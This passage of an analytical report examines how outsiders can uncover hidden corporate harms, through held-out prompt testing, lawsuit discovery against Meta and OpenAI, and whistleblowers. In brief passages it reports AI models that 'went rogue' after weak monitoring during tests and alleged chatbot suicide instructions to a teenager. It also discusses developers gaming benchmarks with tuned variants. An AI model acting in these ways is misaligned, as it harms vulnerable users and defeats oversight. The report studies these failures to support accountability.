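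Other evidence suggests that Meta was addressing the problem, though slowly. After a meeting with Zuckerberg in October 2024, executives set a target of reducing the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 6% a year later. A company interested only in appearances would have little reason to set a private target. In its March announcement, Meta also promised that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70%.

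That promise would leave a tenth of Meta's ad revenue coming from unverified advertisers. Meta's revenue passed $200 billion in 2025 and nearly all of it comes from ads, so that tenth would be worth about $20 billion, more than all the scam revenue in Amin's estimate. Meta says it will come from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop. When The Record asked why the goal was not 100%, the company answered that verification works best as part of a "risk-based approach". Meta could support its claim that these businesses are low-risk by publishing the share of scam ads that come from advertisers it has classed that way.

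In October 2026, Rhode Island sued Meta over scam ads. The state says such ads are still easy to find in the Ad Library, according to *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026). One ad promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions. Meta called the suit "unfounded" (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*). If the state is right, Meta failed to make scam ads unfindable, at least in the United States, perhaps because banned advertisers come back quickly.

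On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken EU law in its handling of scam ads. ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that investigators found millions of deceptive ads, which users in the EU had seen billions of times. Meta "firmly" rejects the finding. The finding is relevant to how large the harm still is, but it provides little evidence about whether the library gave a false picture of that harm.

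### Machine-tested cigarettes

Cigarette makers benefited from a similar gap. From 1967, the US Federal Trade Commission measured tar and nicotine with a machine that took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute. Manufacturers put tiny ventilation holes in their filters, which diluted the smoke with air and lowered the machine's tar readings. Smokers covered the holes with their lips or fingers, and puffed harder and more often to get the nicotine they wanted. In 2001 the US National Cancer Institute concluded that decades of such design changes had brought no meaningful benefit to public health.

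The government chose the machine, which could at least compare brands under identical conditions, so complying with the official test wasn't deceptive in itself. The companies' knowledge turned the low readings into fraud. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that they had known smokers would compensate in this way and had still marketed "light" cigarettes as less harmful.

Testing more cigarettes on the same machine would not have exposed the problem, because every cigarette of a brand scored equally low. Researchers had to measure what smokers absorbed instead, for example by testing their blood. Checking a chatbot with new questions can miss problems in the same way if the questions are short and tidy while troubled users write for hours.

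### Project Daisy

A company can also consider who will notice when it chooses which harm to work on. Project Daisy was a plan at Facebook and Instagram to hide the number of likes on a post from everyone but its author, so that teenagers would worry less about them. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a working paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, reconstructs the plan from files that the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021. According to the files, reputation was one of the project's purposes, because it would signal that the company "cares about wellbeing".

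In tests on Instagram, users came to care less about likes, and revenue fell by 1%, with a margin of error of 0.9 points. The internal researchers leaned towards launching, citing enthusiasm from policymakers, the press and academics, but called it "a judgment call". They advised against launching on Facebook. Teenagers there had reacted much as they did on Instagram, but they made up only about 5% of users, and older people cared little about likes. Instagram released the feature as an opt-in setting in May 2021, 14 months later than planned.

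The working paper concludes that Facebook appears to have chosen Daisy to protect its commercial goals while being seen to act. Even if that is right, the feature could still be useful. The tests also found that people used like counts to pick out popular posts, which is a fair reason to offer a choice. The feature's weakness is that like counts stayed visible by default, so a teenager who never opened the settings saw no difference, even though journalists could write about the whole feature.

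### Safety features that few people use

Parental controls often have the same weakness. Evan Spiegel, the chief executive of Snap, told US senators in January 2024 that Snapchat had about 20 million teenage users in the United States and that about 400,000 of them had linked their accounts to a parent's. Even perfect controls could therefore protect only about 2% of those teenagers, and probably not the ones at greatest risk, since parents who set up such controls tend to be watchful already.

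OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025, which require a parent and a teenager to link their accounts. Outsiders can test whether the controls work by trying to trigger the alerts to parents, but to judge their effect, they also need to know what share of teenage accounts are linked. Low take-up alone is weak evidence of bad faith, because many parents don't know about the controls or don't want them. There is more reason to suspect bad faith if a company knows that few families use a feature and still cites it as the answer to a harm, or if it could turn the protection on for every teenager and does not.

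### A model tuned for a leaderboard

On LMArena, one of the best-known public leaderboards for AI models, visitors ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score that put one of them, Maverick, in second place. The score came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation. Developers who downloaded Maverick got a different version, which ranked 32nd when LMArena later tested it.

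Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of custom variants and that this one was optimised for chat. It also denied a separate rumour that it had trained its models on test questions. Meta had not strictly hidden the substitution, since its announcement mentioned the experimental version, but most readers would have assumed the score described the model they could use. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

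LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. It published more than 2,000 of the votes for inspection and tightened its rules. It also changed its default ranking to adjust for length and formatting, because long, cheerful answers had helped the experimental version.

Private testing can also inflate a model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. LMArena disputed parts of the paper. If 27 equally good variants each receive a score with a random error of about 10 points, the highest-scoring one will on average look about 20 points better than it is. New votes after release gradually correct this if the company releases the variant it tested.

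Llama 4's ranking concerned quality, and it hurt nobody. But a developer could do the same with a safety benchmark by submitting a cautious variant for testing and releasing a different one to the public.

### Comparing watched and held-out cases

Testers need to run two sets of prompts, published and held-out, on at least two dates to find out whether a repair works beyond the cases outsiders know about. The invented figures below are consistent with a filter like the one in the earlier health example, which caught only the questions journalists had published. The held-out prompts match the published ones in subject and difficulty.

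| Harmful answers (invented figures) | Before the fix | After the fix | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published prompts | 20% | 2% | −18 points |
| Held-out prompts | 20% | 18% | −2 points |

Only about 2 points of the improvement applied to questions in general, and the other 18 − 2 = 16 percentage points were specific to prompts that the developer knew outsiders had seen. If users' own questions resemble the held-out set, it is misleading for a developer to cite the 2% as its rate of harmful answers.

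Readers cannot tell from the gap why the repair is so narrow. An engineer who receives a list of failures will sensibly start with those prompts, because blocking them takes an afternoon and leaving them open is dangerous. A broader repair can take weeks, because it requires collecting varied examples, retraining the model and checking that it has not begun to refuse harmless questions. Until that work is finished, an honest developer and a cynical one may have the same scores of 2% and 18%.

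A third measurement, with new held-out prompts, can help separate them. If the held-out rate has dropped to 6% three months later, the first fix was the start of a repair. If it is still 18%, it matters whether the developer has meanwhile described the work as unfinished.

The test also needs enough answers to measure the gap precisely. With 100 answers in each of the four groups, the 16-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the true gap could be as small as about 2 points. With 1,000 answers in each group, the margin shrinks to about 4 points.

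Testers should run both sets of prompts several times on the old version and take the starting rates from those runs. Journalists print a prompt because it produced a bad answer, but chatbots vary their answers, so some of those prompts would do better on a second try even if the developer had changed nothing. Testers have to finish these runs before the developer announces a fix, because the developer may withdraw the old version the same day.

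## Lawsuits that force internal documents into the open

Comparing a model's results on published and held-out prompts can show that a repair is narrow, but not whether the developer knew this when it announced the repair. Proof of that would be in emails, slides and test results, which a company can normally keep private. In the United States, a plaintiff whose lawsuit survives its early stages can demand such records through discovery.

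### From complaint to trial exhibit

The company usually begins by asking the judge to dismiss the complaint. The judge assumes the alleged facts are true and considers whether they would amount to a violation of the law and whether the court has the power to hear the case. If the judge dismisses the complaint, the company hands over no internal documents. Plaintiffs therefore have to describe the concealment fairly specifically before they see the files that would prove it, often by relying on leaks and press reports.

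New Mexico sued Meta on 5 December 2023. Meta moved the case to federal court and, after it returned to state court, argued that New Mexico's courts had no jurisdiction over the company. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the judge rejected that argument on 21 June 2024, more than six months after the state sued.

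Next, the plaintiffs send written requests for documents. The two sides negotiate whose files the company will search, for which words, and how far back. Documents outside those limits stay hidden, even though the company never refused to produce them. For example, a search for "addiction" will miss the work of a team that writes "problematic use".

The start date of a document request matters because a company may learn of a danger before it sells the product. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Discovery Analysis* (2025) describes a court that let plaintiffs seek TikTok's records back to January 2016, about a year before the app's launch. The plaintiffs had argued that differences between TikTok and its sister apps bore on what the company knew and whether a safer design was feasible. In a chatbot case, requests that start at the launch date would miss earlier safety tests.

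Plaintiffs also ask for figures, and the company decides how to count them. *Meta Must Redo User Engagement Data In Mental Health MDL* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a federal judge ordered Meta to supply new data on how long people spend on Instagram and Facebook, after state attorneys general argued that its figures were skewed downward. The order does not establish that Meta skewed them on purpose, but objecting to the figures required knowing enough about the data.

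The judge usually issues a protective order before a company hands over sensitive documents. The order makes companies more willing to share documents, and it shields employees and users named in them. But the company normally decides which documents to mark as confidential, and a lawyer who finds evidence of a danger in a marked document generally cannot warn the public about it.

The company also holds back documents it considers privileged. It must list them in a privilege log and describe each one well enough for the plaintiffs to assess the privilege claim, without revealing the legal advice. A vague or mistaken entry can keep a document hidden for years, because the plaintiffs have to challenge the claim without having read the document.

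In March 2026, school districts and attorneys general complained that Meta had removed more than 73,841 documents from its privilege logs and produced them months after the period for gathering facts had closed. Atkins (2026), in *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log*, reports that they planned to ask the judge to penalise Meta. Meta may have claimed privilege excessively as a tactic, or hurried reviewers may have marked everything with a lawyer's name on it as privileged. Either way, the plaintiffs had probably questioned many witnesses without those documents.

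If the two sides cannot agree, a judge decides, sometimes after reading the disputed pages in private. In federal court this is often a magistrate judge, who handles disputes before trial. The judge reviews only the documents that someone has challenged, so any others stay hidden.

Once lawyers quote a document in a court filing, the public has a much stronger claim to see it, because US court records are open by default. The company can ask the judge to seal particular passages, and the arguments can take months. The docket of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California for late March 2026 lists several motions to file papers under seal and six batches of exhibits from Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube labeled "partially unsealed". Lawyers usually quote only a small share of the documents they obtain, and the rest never enter the court record.

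At trial, lawyers show exhibits in open court and witnesses explain them under oath. The judge can still exclude evidence. In New Mexico, the judge kept most of the evidence about harm to the whole state from the jury to avoid confusing two legal questions, and heard it himself later. If the company settles before trial, most exhibits may never become public.

### The fight over Meta's legal advice

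Privilege is an especially serious obstacle when lawyers may have influenced the research itself. The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 over alleged violations of its consumer protection law, and Meta began handing over documents in January 2024. The District's lawyers told Meta that four of the documents seemed to contain legal advice. Meta then "clawed back" those four, demanding their return as privileged, and the District asked the court to rule that Meta could not withhold them.

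On 23 October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams ruled for the District that four documents were not privileged, after reading them in private (*Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*). The documents were messages between Meta researchers, written between November 2022 and July 2023. In two of them, researchers relayed lawyers' advice to remove parts of their research that showed Meta knew how vulnerable teenagers are at their stage of development, on the grounds that government investigators could use the material. The third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the litigation risk. The fourth recounted advice about a presentation for executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

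Williams rejected two of the District's three arguments. The first was that Meta had lost its privilege by describing the documents too poorly in its log. She had read the documents, and both sides accepted that they generally contained privileged communications, so she assumed for the sake of argument that they were privileged.

The second argument was that Meta had waived the privilege by speaking publicly about the subject. In October 2021 its president of global affairs had denied that the company commissions research and then brushes it "under the carpet". Williams held that a company waives privilege by revealing particular legal advice, not by making general claims about the same topic. A public denial therefore does not, by itself, give plaintiffs access to privileged documents that might contradict it.

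The District won on its third argument, the crime-fraud exception. Under District law, it needed to show probable cause to believe that Meta had consulted lawyers for help with a crime or fraud and had misused their advice. Williams also applied the exception to other misconduct that is "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system". Lawsuits over teenagers' mental health had been pending against Meta in federal court since at least October 2022. In her view, advising researchers to change their work to limit Meta's liability in those cases met the test.

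The judge noted in a footnote that she had found only probable cause and had not been asked to decide whether Meta had committed a crime, fraud or misconduct. Meta called the messages "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025).

Meta's answer does not rule out that researchers left findings out of reports or never ran studies, since neither requires deleting anything. But a lawyer can have an innocent reason to advise removing a passage, such as a careless sentence about what "Meta knows" that the data do not support. As with the reviews of OpenAI's research, only the drafts could show whether the advice was innocent.

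Other judges reached different conclusions in 2026:

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2025 | District of Columbia trial court | The crime-fraud exception covers the four documents |
| Early January 2026 | The same court | Williams refuses to reconsider |
| January 2026 | Federal court in California | The exception does not cover certain documents about research on young users |
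| 18 May 2026, unsealed 2 June | Federal court in California | Messages with lawyers about a slide deck stay privileged, but Meta must produce the original deck |
| 16 July 2026 | District of Columbia Court of Appeals | The court refuses to overturn the trial court's orders |

In January, Williams wrote that Meta could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). She also refused to let Meta appeal immediately and gave it until 12 January to produce the documents, according to *Judge Blocks Meta's Bid to Hide Key Documents* by Beasley Allen, a law firm that represents families suing Meta.

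Field (2026) reports in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* that the January federal ruling came within days of hers. The May ruling concerned an employee's messages with in-house lawyers who had urged changes to a slide deck. Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reports that Magistrate Judge Peter Kang held that the messages were privileged, despite repeated attempts by state attorneys general to invoke the crime-fraud exception.

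Much of the disagreement probably comes from the different legal standards. Federal courts in California follow a 2007 appeals court decision that requires the party seeking documents in a civil case to show that the exception more likely than not applies. Probable cause is a lower standard, so the same messages could meet the test in Washington and fail it in California. The California test also requires a criminal or fraudulent scheme, whereas Williams relied on misconduct, which is broader. And the courts may have been looking at different messages.

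Whether the crime-fraud exception applies can also depend on when a document was written. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright suit about AI training, authors tried to use the exception to obtain a Meta document. Magistrate Judge Hixson (2025) refused because they had cited no authority for applying it to a document written after the alleged crime was complete. They had not argued that the crime was still going on. The exception is therefore more likely to reach the documents of lawyers who help plan a concealment than those of lawyers who defend the company afterwards.

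The July decision is only a weak endorsement of Williams. Meta had asked for mandamus, an exceptional order that corrects a lower court's clear error. The appeal court would have granted it only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used legal advice to further a fraud, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). The judges decided only that Williams was not plainly wrong, not that Meta had committed fraud.

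The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had supported Meta's petition. Its *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* argues that her reading of the exception threatens "routine attorney advice". This worry is reasonable, because companies should be able to ask a lawyer whether a draft is accurate or needlessly damaging, and staff will stop asking if courts treat every such question as a sign of fraud. But advising researchers not to run a study because its result could be used in court goes beyond correcting their wording, and it leaves the company and everyone else knowing less about the harm.

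Kang's solution may be easier to apply in other cases. Plaintiffs who have the original deck and the later versions can see which findings disappeared, and often when, without reading the lawyers' messages. They still may not learn who asked for the change or why, though witnesses can provide some of that information. In August 2026 the trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to impose a broad bar on a former researcher's testimony about Meta's in-house lawyers, though she questioned its relevance, according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026).

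### The New Mexico verdict and judgment

A jury in Santa Fe heard New Mexico's case from 2 February to 24 March 2026 and found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act. It counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, which comes to $375 million.

The 75,000 are people, not false statements. The judge had told jurors to estimate how many New Mexicans under 18 had used the platforms because they had not been properly informed of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had been. For comparison, Instagram averaged about 180,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state between 2018 and 2024.

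In May, Judge Biedscheid heard a second phase of the case without a jury. On 6 August he ruled that Meta's platforms had substantially contributed to a public nuisance, in this case a statewide crisis in young people's mental health and safety. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm, according to KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M for youth harm abatement* (2026). Together with the earlier sum, the total is $942 million.

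The judgment cites internal documents by date and exhibit number, so readers can see what people at Meta had written by then:

- In 2018, an internal report described features such as autoplay and endless scroll as "addictive-like".
- In June 2019, a document on inappropriate contact with children reported that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers.
- In May 2020, a presentation drawing on nearly 80 of Meta's own studies described teenagers as "very vulnerable" because emotion, novelty and reward drive their behaviour.
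- In October 2020, an employee wrote in a chat that the feature "People You May Know" was responsible for 80% of rule-breaking connections between adults and minors.
- In August 2022, a presentation on late-night use reported that 18.3% of teenagers using Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use.

Some of these records are stronger evidence than others. The chat message is one employee's assertion, whereas the 2019 figure came from a document reporting internal tests. "Behaviour associated with problematic use" is not a diagnosis of addiction. The August 2022 presentation carries a defence exhibit number, so the state did not choose all of the evidence.

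Meta's lawyers told the jury that the company discloses risks and tries to remove harmful material, but acknowledged that some gets through. WTOP's *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law at trial* (2026) reports that Meta said it would appeal the verdict and that it is open about how hard such material is to find. Meta's main evidence was a series of public reports on the prevalence of content that breaks its rules.

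Biedscheid found these reports insufficient to inform users or to correct Meta's misrepresentations. A courtroom demonstration showed that users had to open a menu, then the help page, then the community guidelines to reach the reports. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, testified that the reports measure how well Meta complies with "its own ability to detect problems". The reports would therefore leave out any harm that Meta's systems miss, however common it was.

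Some of the judge's findings favored Meta. He accepted that it had significantly improved protections for teenagers during the litigation, that its services are valuable, and that other companies share responsibility. Snapchat, for instance, is the main platform criminals use for sextortion, in which they threaten to expose a victim's sexual images. He also refused to order changes to Meta's algorithms, calling the state's proposals vague. These findings are compatible with the jury's verdict, since a company can mislead people about a risk and later reduce it.

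The judgment also covers chatbots. Biedscheid observed that Meta had presented much evidence of how hard teenagers work to evade its age checks, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that users did not use its chatbots as intended. He found such misuse "reasonably expected" and ordered Meta to prevent its chatbots from having romantic or sexualised exchanges with New Mexicans under 18. The ruling does not bind other chatbot developers, but they may find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen such use.

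A New Mexico jury also found that Meta had wilfully lied on 26 occasions about data privacy, hate speech, misinformation and an investigation of app developers, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. This number counts separate lies found by the jury, unlike the 75,000 violations.

### The states' federal settlement

The federal case over teenagers ended differently. State attorneys general and Meta's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) lists 29 plaintiffs, including the four states that took Meta to trial. They filed their complaint on 24 October 2023, accusing Meta of repeatedly misleading the public about the dangers of Facebook and Instagram. Meta maintained that it had always acted reasonably and lawfully.

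According to Atkins (2026), in *Meta To Head To Aug. Advisory Trial In States' Addiction MDL*, Judge Gonzalez Rogers planned to decide the states' claims herself, with a nonbinding verdict from eight jurors to advise her.

The trial began on 18 August, and the two sides announced a deal eight days later. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) puts the payment at up to $17 billion over ten years, a rounding of the $17.1 billion in press reports. It gives the number of attorneys general as 51, including those of the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and two other US territories. California's share would be between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion. The deal needed the judge's approval to take effect.

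The payments average at most about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's revenue in 2025. The product changes may matter more. They include a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a ban on showing them like counts, and an outside auditor. The deal also forbids Meta to make false or misleading statements about its safety features, though none of the terms is an admission that it had done so before.

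James Steyer's view that evidence at the trial helped bring about the deal has some support. Law360's *How States' 'Perry Mason Moment' Led To $17B Meta Deal* credits the states' lawyers with a quick change of strategy during the trial. But the joint motion records more than two years of complex settlement talks, and much of the deal may have been in place before the first witness testified. The evidence could have affected the settlement's size or timing without being the reason for it.

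The public record is much thinner than the one from New Mexico, where ten weeks of testimony filled more than 21,000 pages of transcript and a judge wrote findings on what it proved. Because the District of Columbia joined the settlement, the four documents its lawyers spent almost a year trying to obtain in a dispute over privilege are unlikely to be examined at trial.

### Discovery against AI developers

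The ChatGPT injury suits raise the issue of concealment most directly. On 3 February 2026, suits from across California joined JCCP 5431, a coordinated proceeding that puts similar cases before one court in San Francisco. One of them is Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, brought by Cedric Lacey, whose 17-year-old son Amaurie died by suicide in June 2025. Lacey alleges that ChatGPT made his son psychologically dependent on it and gave him instructions for suicide. He also alleges that OpenAI rushed the model involved, GPT-4o, to market without meaningful safety testing.

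Discovery could show what OpenAI knew and when. The most useful records would be the results of safety tests on GPT-4o, a list of who received them before the model's release, and any later count of conversations about suicide. Lawyers could compare these records with OpenAI's public statements at the time. If the tests found no suicide risk, Lacey might still prove that the design was unsafe, but he would have little evidence that OpenAI hid anything.

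Discovery has gone further in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, which combines 16 suits by news organisations and authors. In October 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to hand over Slack messages and emails about its training data, including the deletion of files from a pirate library. She rejected most of its confidentiality claims because the messages were not legal advice, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). The plaintiffs' request for messages with lawyers about the deletion was still pending.

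The dispute over chat logs is more relevant to measuring harm. The news organisations first asked for 120 million logs, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to search the 20 million for keywords and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang rejected this, and on 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order for the whole sample, as National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reports.

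OpenAI argued that the other logs were irrelevant and that producing them would needlessly invade users' privacy. Wang held that they could show whether ChatGPT competes with the plaintiffs' work in ordinary use, which bears on whether OpenAI had a right to copy it. Stein called users' privacy interests "sincere" but found that the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details and the existing protective order protected them enough.

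The same reasoning could help plaintiffs in a case about psychological harm. If a sample of 20 million conversations is random, a harm that occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations will appear about 200 times. A keyword search can't show how common the harm is, because it finds only users who typed the chosen words and misses those who hinted at suicide without naming it.

However, the families suing OpenAI can't just use the sample from the copyright case. A protective order limits who may use it, and because identifying details were removed, it may be hard to tell which users were children. The families would need their own sample, including users' ages and the model version where possible.

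Schliep (2026) reports in *OpenAI Must Produce Chat Logs, Exec Diary In Copyright MDL* that a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to produce an executive's personal journal and tens of millions of chat logs. Private notes can show what an executive believed on a given day, but not that the company shared the belief or acted on it.

Lawyers can use evidence from one case to decide what to ask for in another. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over its shift from a nonprofit towards a for-profit business. The exhibits in *Musk v. Altman* include a diary kept by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Musk is a billionaire and can afford years of litigation that an injured user can't. But the dispute is mainly about control, money and promises between founders, so its exhibits are better evidence of how candid OpenAI's leaders were with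 each other than of what they knew about harm to users.

Kentucky has sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. An unredacted version of the state's complaint shows passages blacked out in the public version. Attorneys general can often demand documents before they sue, so a complaint may quote internal records long before discovery begins.

### Limits of lawsuits as evidence

Lawsuits are slow. New Mexico waited 26 months for its trial, and the 29 states waited almost 34. The internal documents in the New Mexico list date from 2018 to 2022. That delay is tolerable when a court is deciding whether a company lied, but such a slow process does little to help people using the product now. Developers replace AI models within months, so a chatbot may no longer be available by the time a jury learns what staff knew about it.

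Many disputes never reach a public court. Consumer contracts often require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case. The parties usually exchange fewer documents than they would in court, and the public rarely sees any of them. Attorneys general suing on behalf of the public generally are not bound by these contracts because they did not sign them, but they can still settle early, as they did with Meta. A family may have even more reason to settle if it needs the money or does not want strangers to read a dead child's messages.

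Conversations can also disappear because users delete them and companies routinely erase old records, often for good privacy reasons. US law requires a company to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, but parents may not discover what their child typed until much later. The plaintiffs in the copyright cases could ask for 20 million logs only because OpenAI had preserved tens of billions. But preserving records also means a company may keep conversations that users believed they had erased.

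Removing names does not fully protect those users. Someone who tells a chatbot about an illness, a job and a family quarrel may be recognisable from the details. Stein reasoned that users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose calls were secretly recorded. That is true, but probably few of them expected newspapers' lawyers to read their conversations. A court could reduce the intrusion by letting a neutral expert count harmful exchanges and release only the totals and a few full conversations for checking.

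Discovery can also be painful for the people who sue. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, are suing OpenAI, which asked them for any eulogies and a list of everyone who attended his memorial service. A defendant is entitled to look for other causes of a death, and the people closest to him may be witnesses. But a list of mourners is an indirect way to find them, and such requests may deter other families from suing. Judges can limit the requests to people who knew about the teenager's health or his use of OpenAI's chatbot.

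Lawyers select documents to win, so a complaint may quote the worst sentence of a long discussion and leave out the reply that corrected it. A trial partly corrects this, because the other side can show the rest of the document and question whoever wrote it. Meta said the school districts' brief that revealed Project Mercury used "cherry-picked quotes." That objection was more plausible before trial than it would be after one.

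Finally, discovery exposes companies more when they have studied a harm than when they have not. The New Mexico judgment could cite a presentation based on nearly 80 internal studies because Meta had paid for the research. A developer might conclude that it is safer not to count harmful conversations, and the four District of Columbia documents suggest that lawyers do give such advice. Courts can weaken that incentive by treating a failure to investigate an obvious danger as a fault in itself.

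## Employees who disclose what the company knows

Discovery can take years, and it produces only the documents that lawyers know to ask for. An employee can tell a regulator within days which file to look for. In the invented health example, the case against the company depends on a second sample of conversations, from June, that showed no improvement. Outsiders would have no reason to suspect that this sample existed. An employee could disclose it and say which managers received the result and what they decided to do.

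Insiders often know only one or two of these facts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, describes a fuller set. Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Reporters saw the messages. Executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. Months later, OpenAI's models went rogue. A warning that came true is easy to overrate, because executives receive many warnings and journalists look for the ones that came true. Still, this warning was in writing, its recipients are known, and they answered it. In AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), five unnamed people say that staff raised security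 concerns before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, which is much weaker evidence of what any particular executive knew.

### The route to a regulator, a court or the press

Employees usually tell a manager first. This gives the company a chance to fix the problem and creates a dated record of what managers knew, even if they do nothing. But the report may embarrass the managers who receive it, and US law protects internal reports unevenly. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 forbids retaliation against people who report securities violations, but the Supreme Court held in 2018 that this covers only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Workers at listed companies have separate protection for internal reports of fraud.

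An anonymous hotline lowers the risk of reporting. OpenAI introduced one, the Integrity Line, in March 2024. In a letter to Sam Altman that August, the Office of Senator Warren (2024) asked how many reports the line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether the company had disciplined anyone who used it. The answers would be much better evidence of how well the hotline works than the fact that it exists.

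An employee can next report to a regulator. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in larger cases, and companies may not stop anyone from contacting it. However, the SEC polices what companies tell investors, so harm to users is relevant mainly when a company has misled investors about it. Regulators also work confidentially, so the public may hear nothing for years.

Court testimony is more reliable than an interview because the witness is under oath and the company's lawyers can cross-examine them. A subpoena, which is an order to testify, also gives the witness some protection against a claim that they broke confidentiality. The company may still object that the testimony would reveal legal advice.

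Going to the press is fast, but in the United States it usually has the least legal protection. The company can fire the source or sue for breach of contract. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* reports one unnamed person's claim that OpenAI's security team feeds news stories into a version of ChatGPT with access to employees' Slack messages and emails. The system then suggests which files contained the leaked information and who could open them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way, but the story alone could discourage employees from leaking.

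Jeffrey Wigand faced most of these risks. He was head of research at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson until it fired him in 1993, and he had signed a confidentiality agreement. In 1995 he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the company's chief executive had misled Congress about nicotine. CBS held the interview back because its lawyers feared being sued for encouraging him to break the agreement. That November he testified in Mississippi's case against the industry, although a Kentucky court had ordered him to keep the company's secrets. CBS broadcast the interview only after the *Wall Street Journal* published his testimony. Brown & Williamson sued him, and its investigators compiled a 500-page dossier attacking his character.

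The dossier could damage Wigand's credibility, but not that of the company's own documents. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for Brown & Williamson, had secretly copied about 4,000 pages of them, and the copies reached journalists and a university professor in 1994. In a 1963 memo, the company's general counsel had called nicotine addictive and said the company was in the business of selling it. Because Williams and Wigand had obtained their information separately, each man's disclosures made the other's more believable.

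In 2021, Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before she left the company. She filed complaints with the SEC, gave the files to the Wall Street Journal and testified to the Senate. According to the best-known slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that most of them had said Instagram made no difference or helped. The correction is fair, and Facebook could make it because Haugen had released the research as well as her opinion of it. By replying, Facebook also confirmed that it had known of the result.

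### Meta's surveys and its published figures

Arturo Béjar led user-safety engineering teams at Facebook until 2015 and returned as a consultant to Instagram in 2019. On 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified, he emailed Mark Zuckerberg and other executives a warning that drew on the company's own user surveys. He later told senators that Zuckerberg never answered. The email shows when the warning reached Zuckerberg's inbox, but not whether he read it.

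One of these surveys covered about 238,000 Instagram users and their experiences in the previous seven days. Among those aged 13 to 15, 13% reported unwanted sexual advances. The states' 2023 complaint against Meta compares the survey's bullying figures with the company's public report for the year of the survey. In the survey, 28.3% of users said they had witnessed bullying within the past week, and 8.1% said they had been bullied. Meta's report put the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Instagram at 0.05% to 0.06%.

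These figures look contradictory, but most of the gap could be arithmetic. Meta's prevalence is the share of *views* that land on content breaking its rules, whereas the survey counts *people* who had the experience at least once in a week. If each view has a probability *p* of showing bullying, and views are independent, a person who makes *n* views has this chance of seeing it at least once:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

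With *p* at 0.055% and 600 views a week, the result is 28%, almost exactly the survey's figure. The 600 is an assumption, though, and bullying clusters, so some users see a lot of it and others see none. With clustering, it would take more than 600 views a week to reach 28%.

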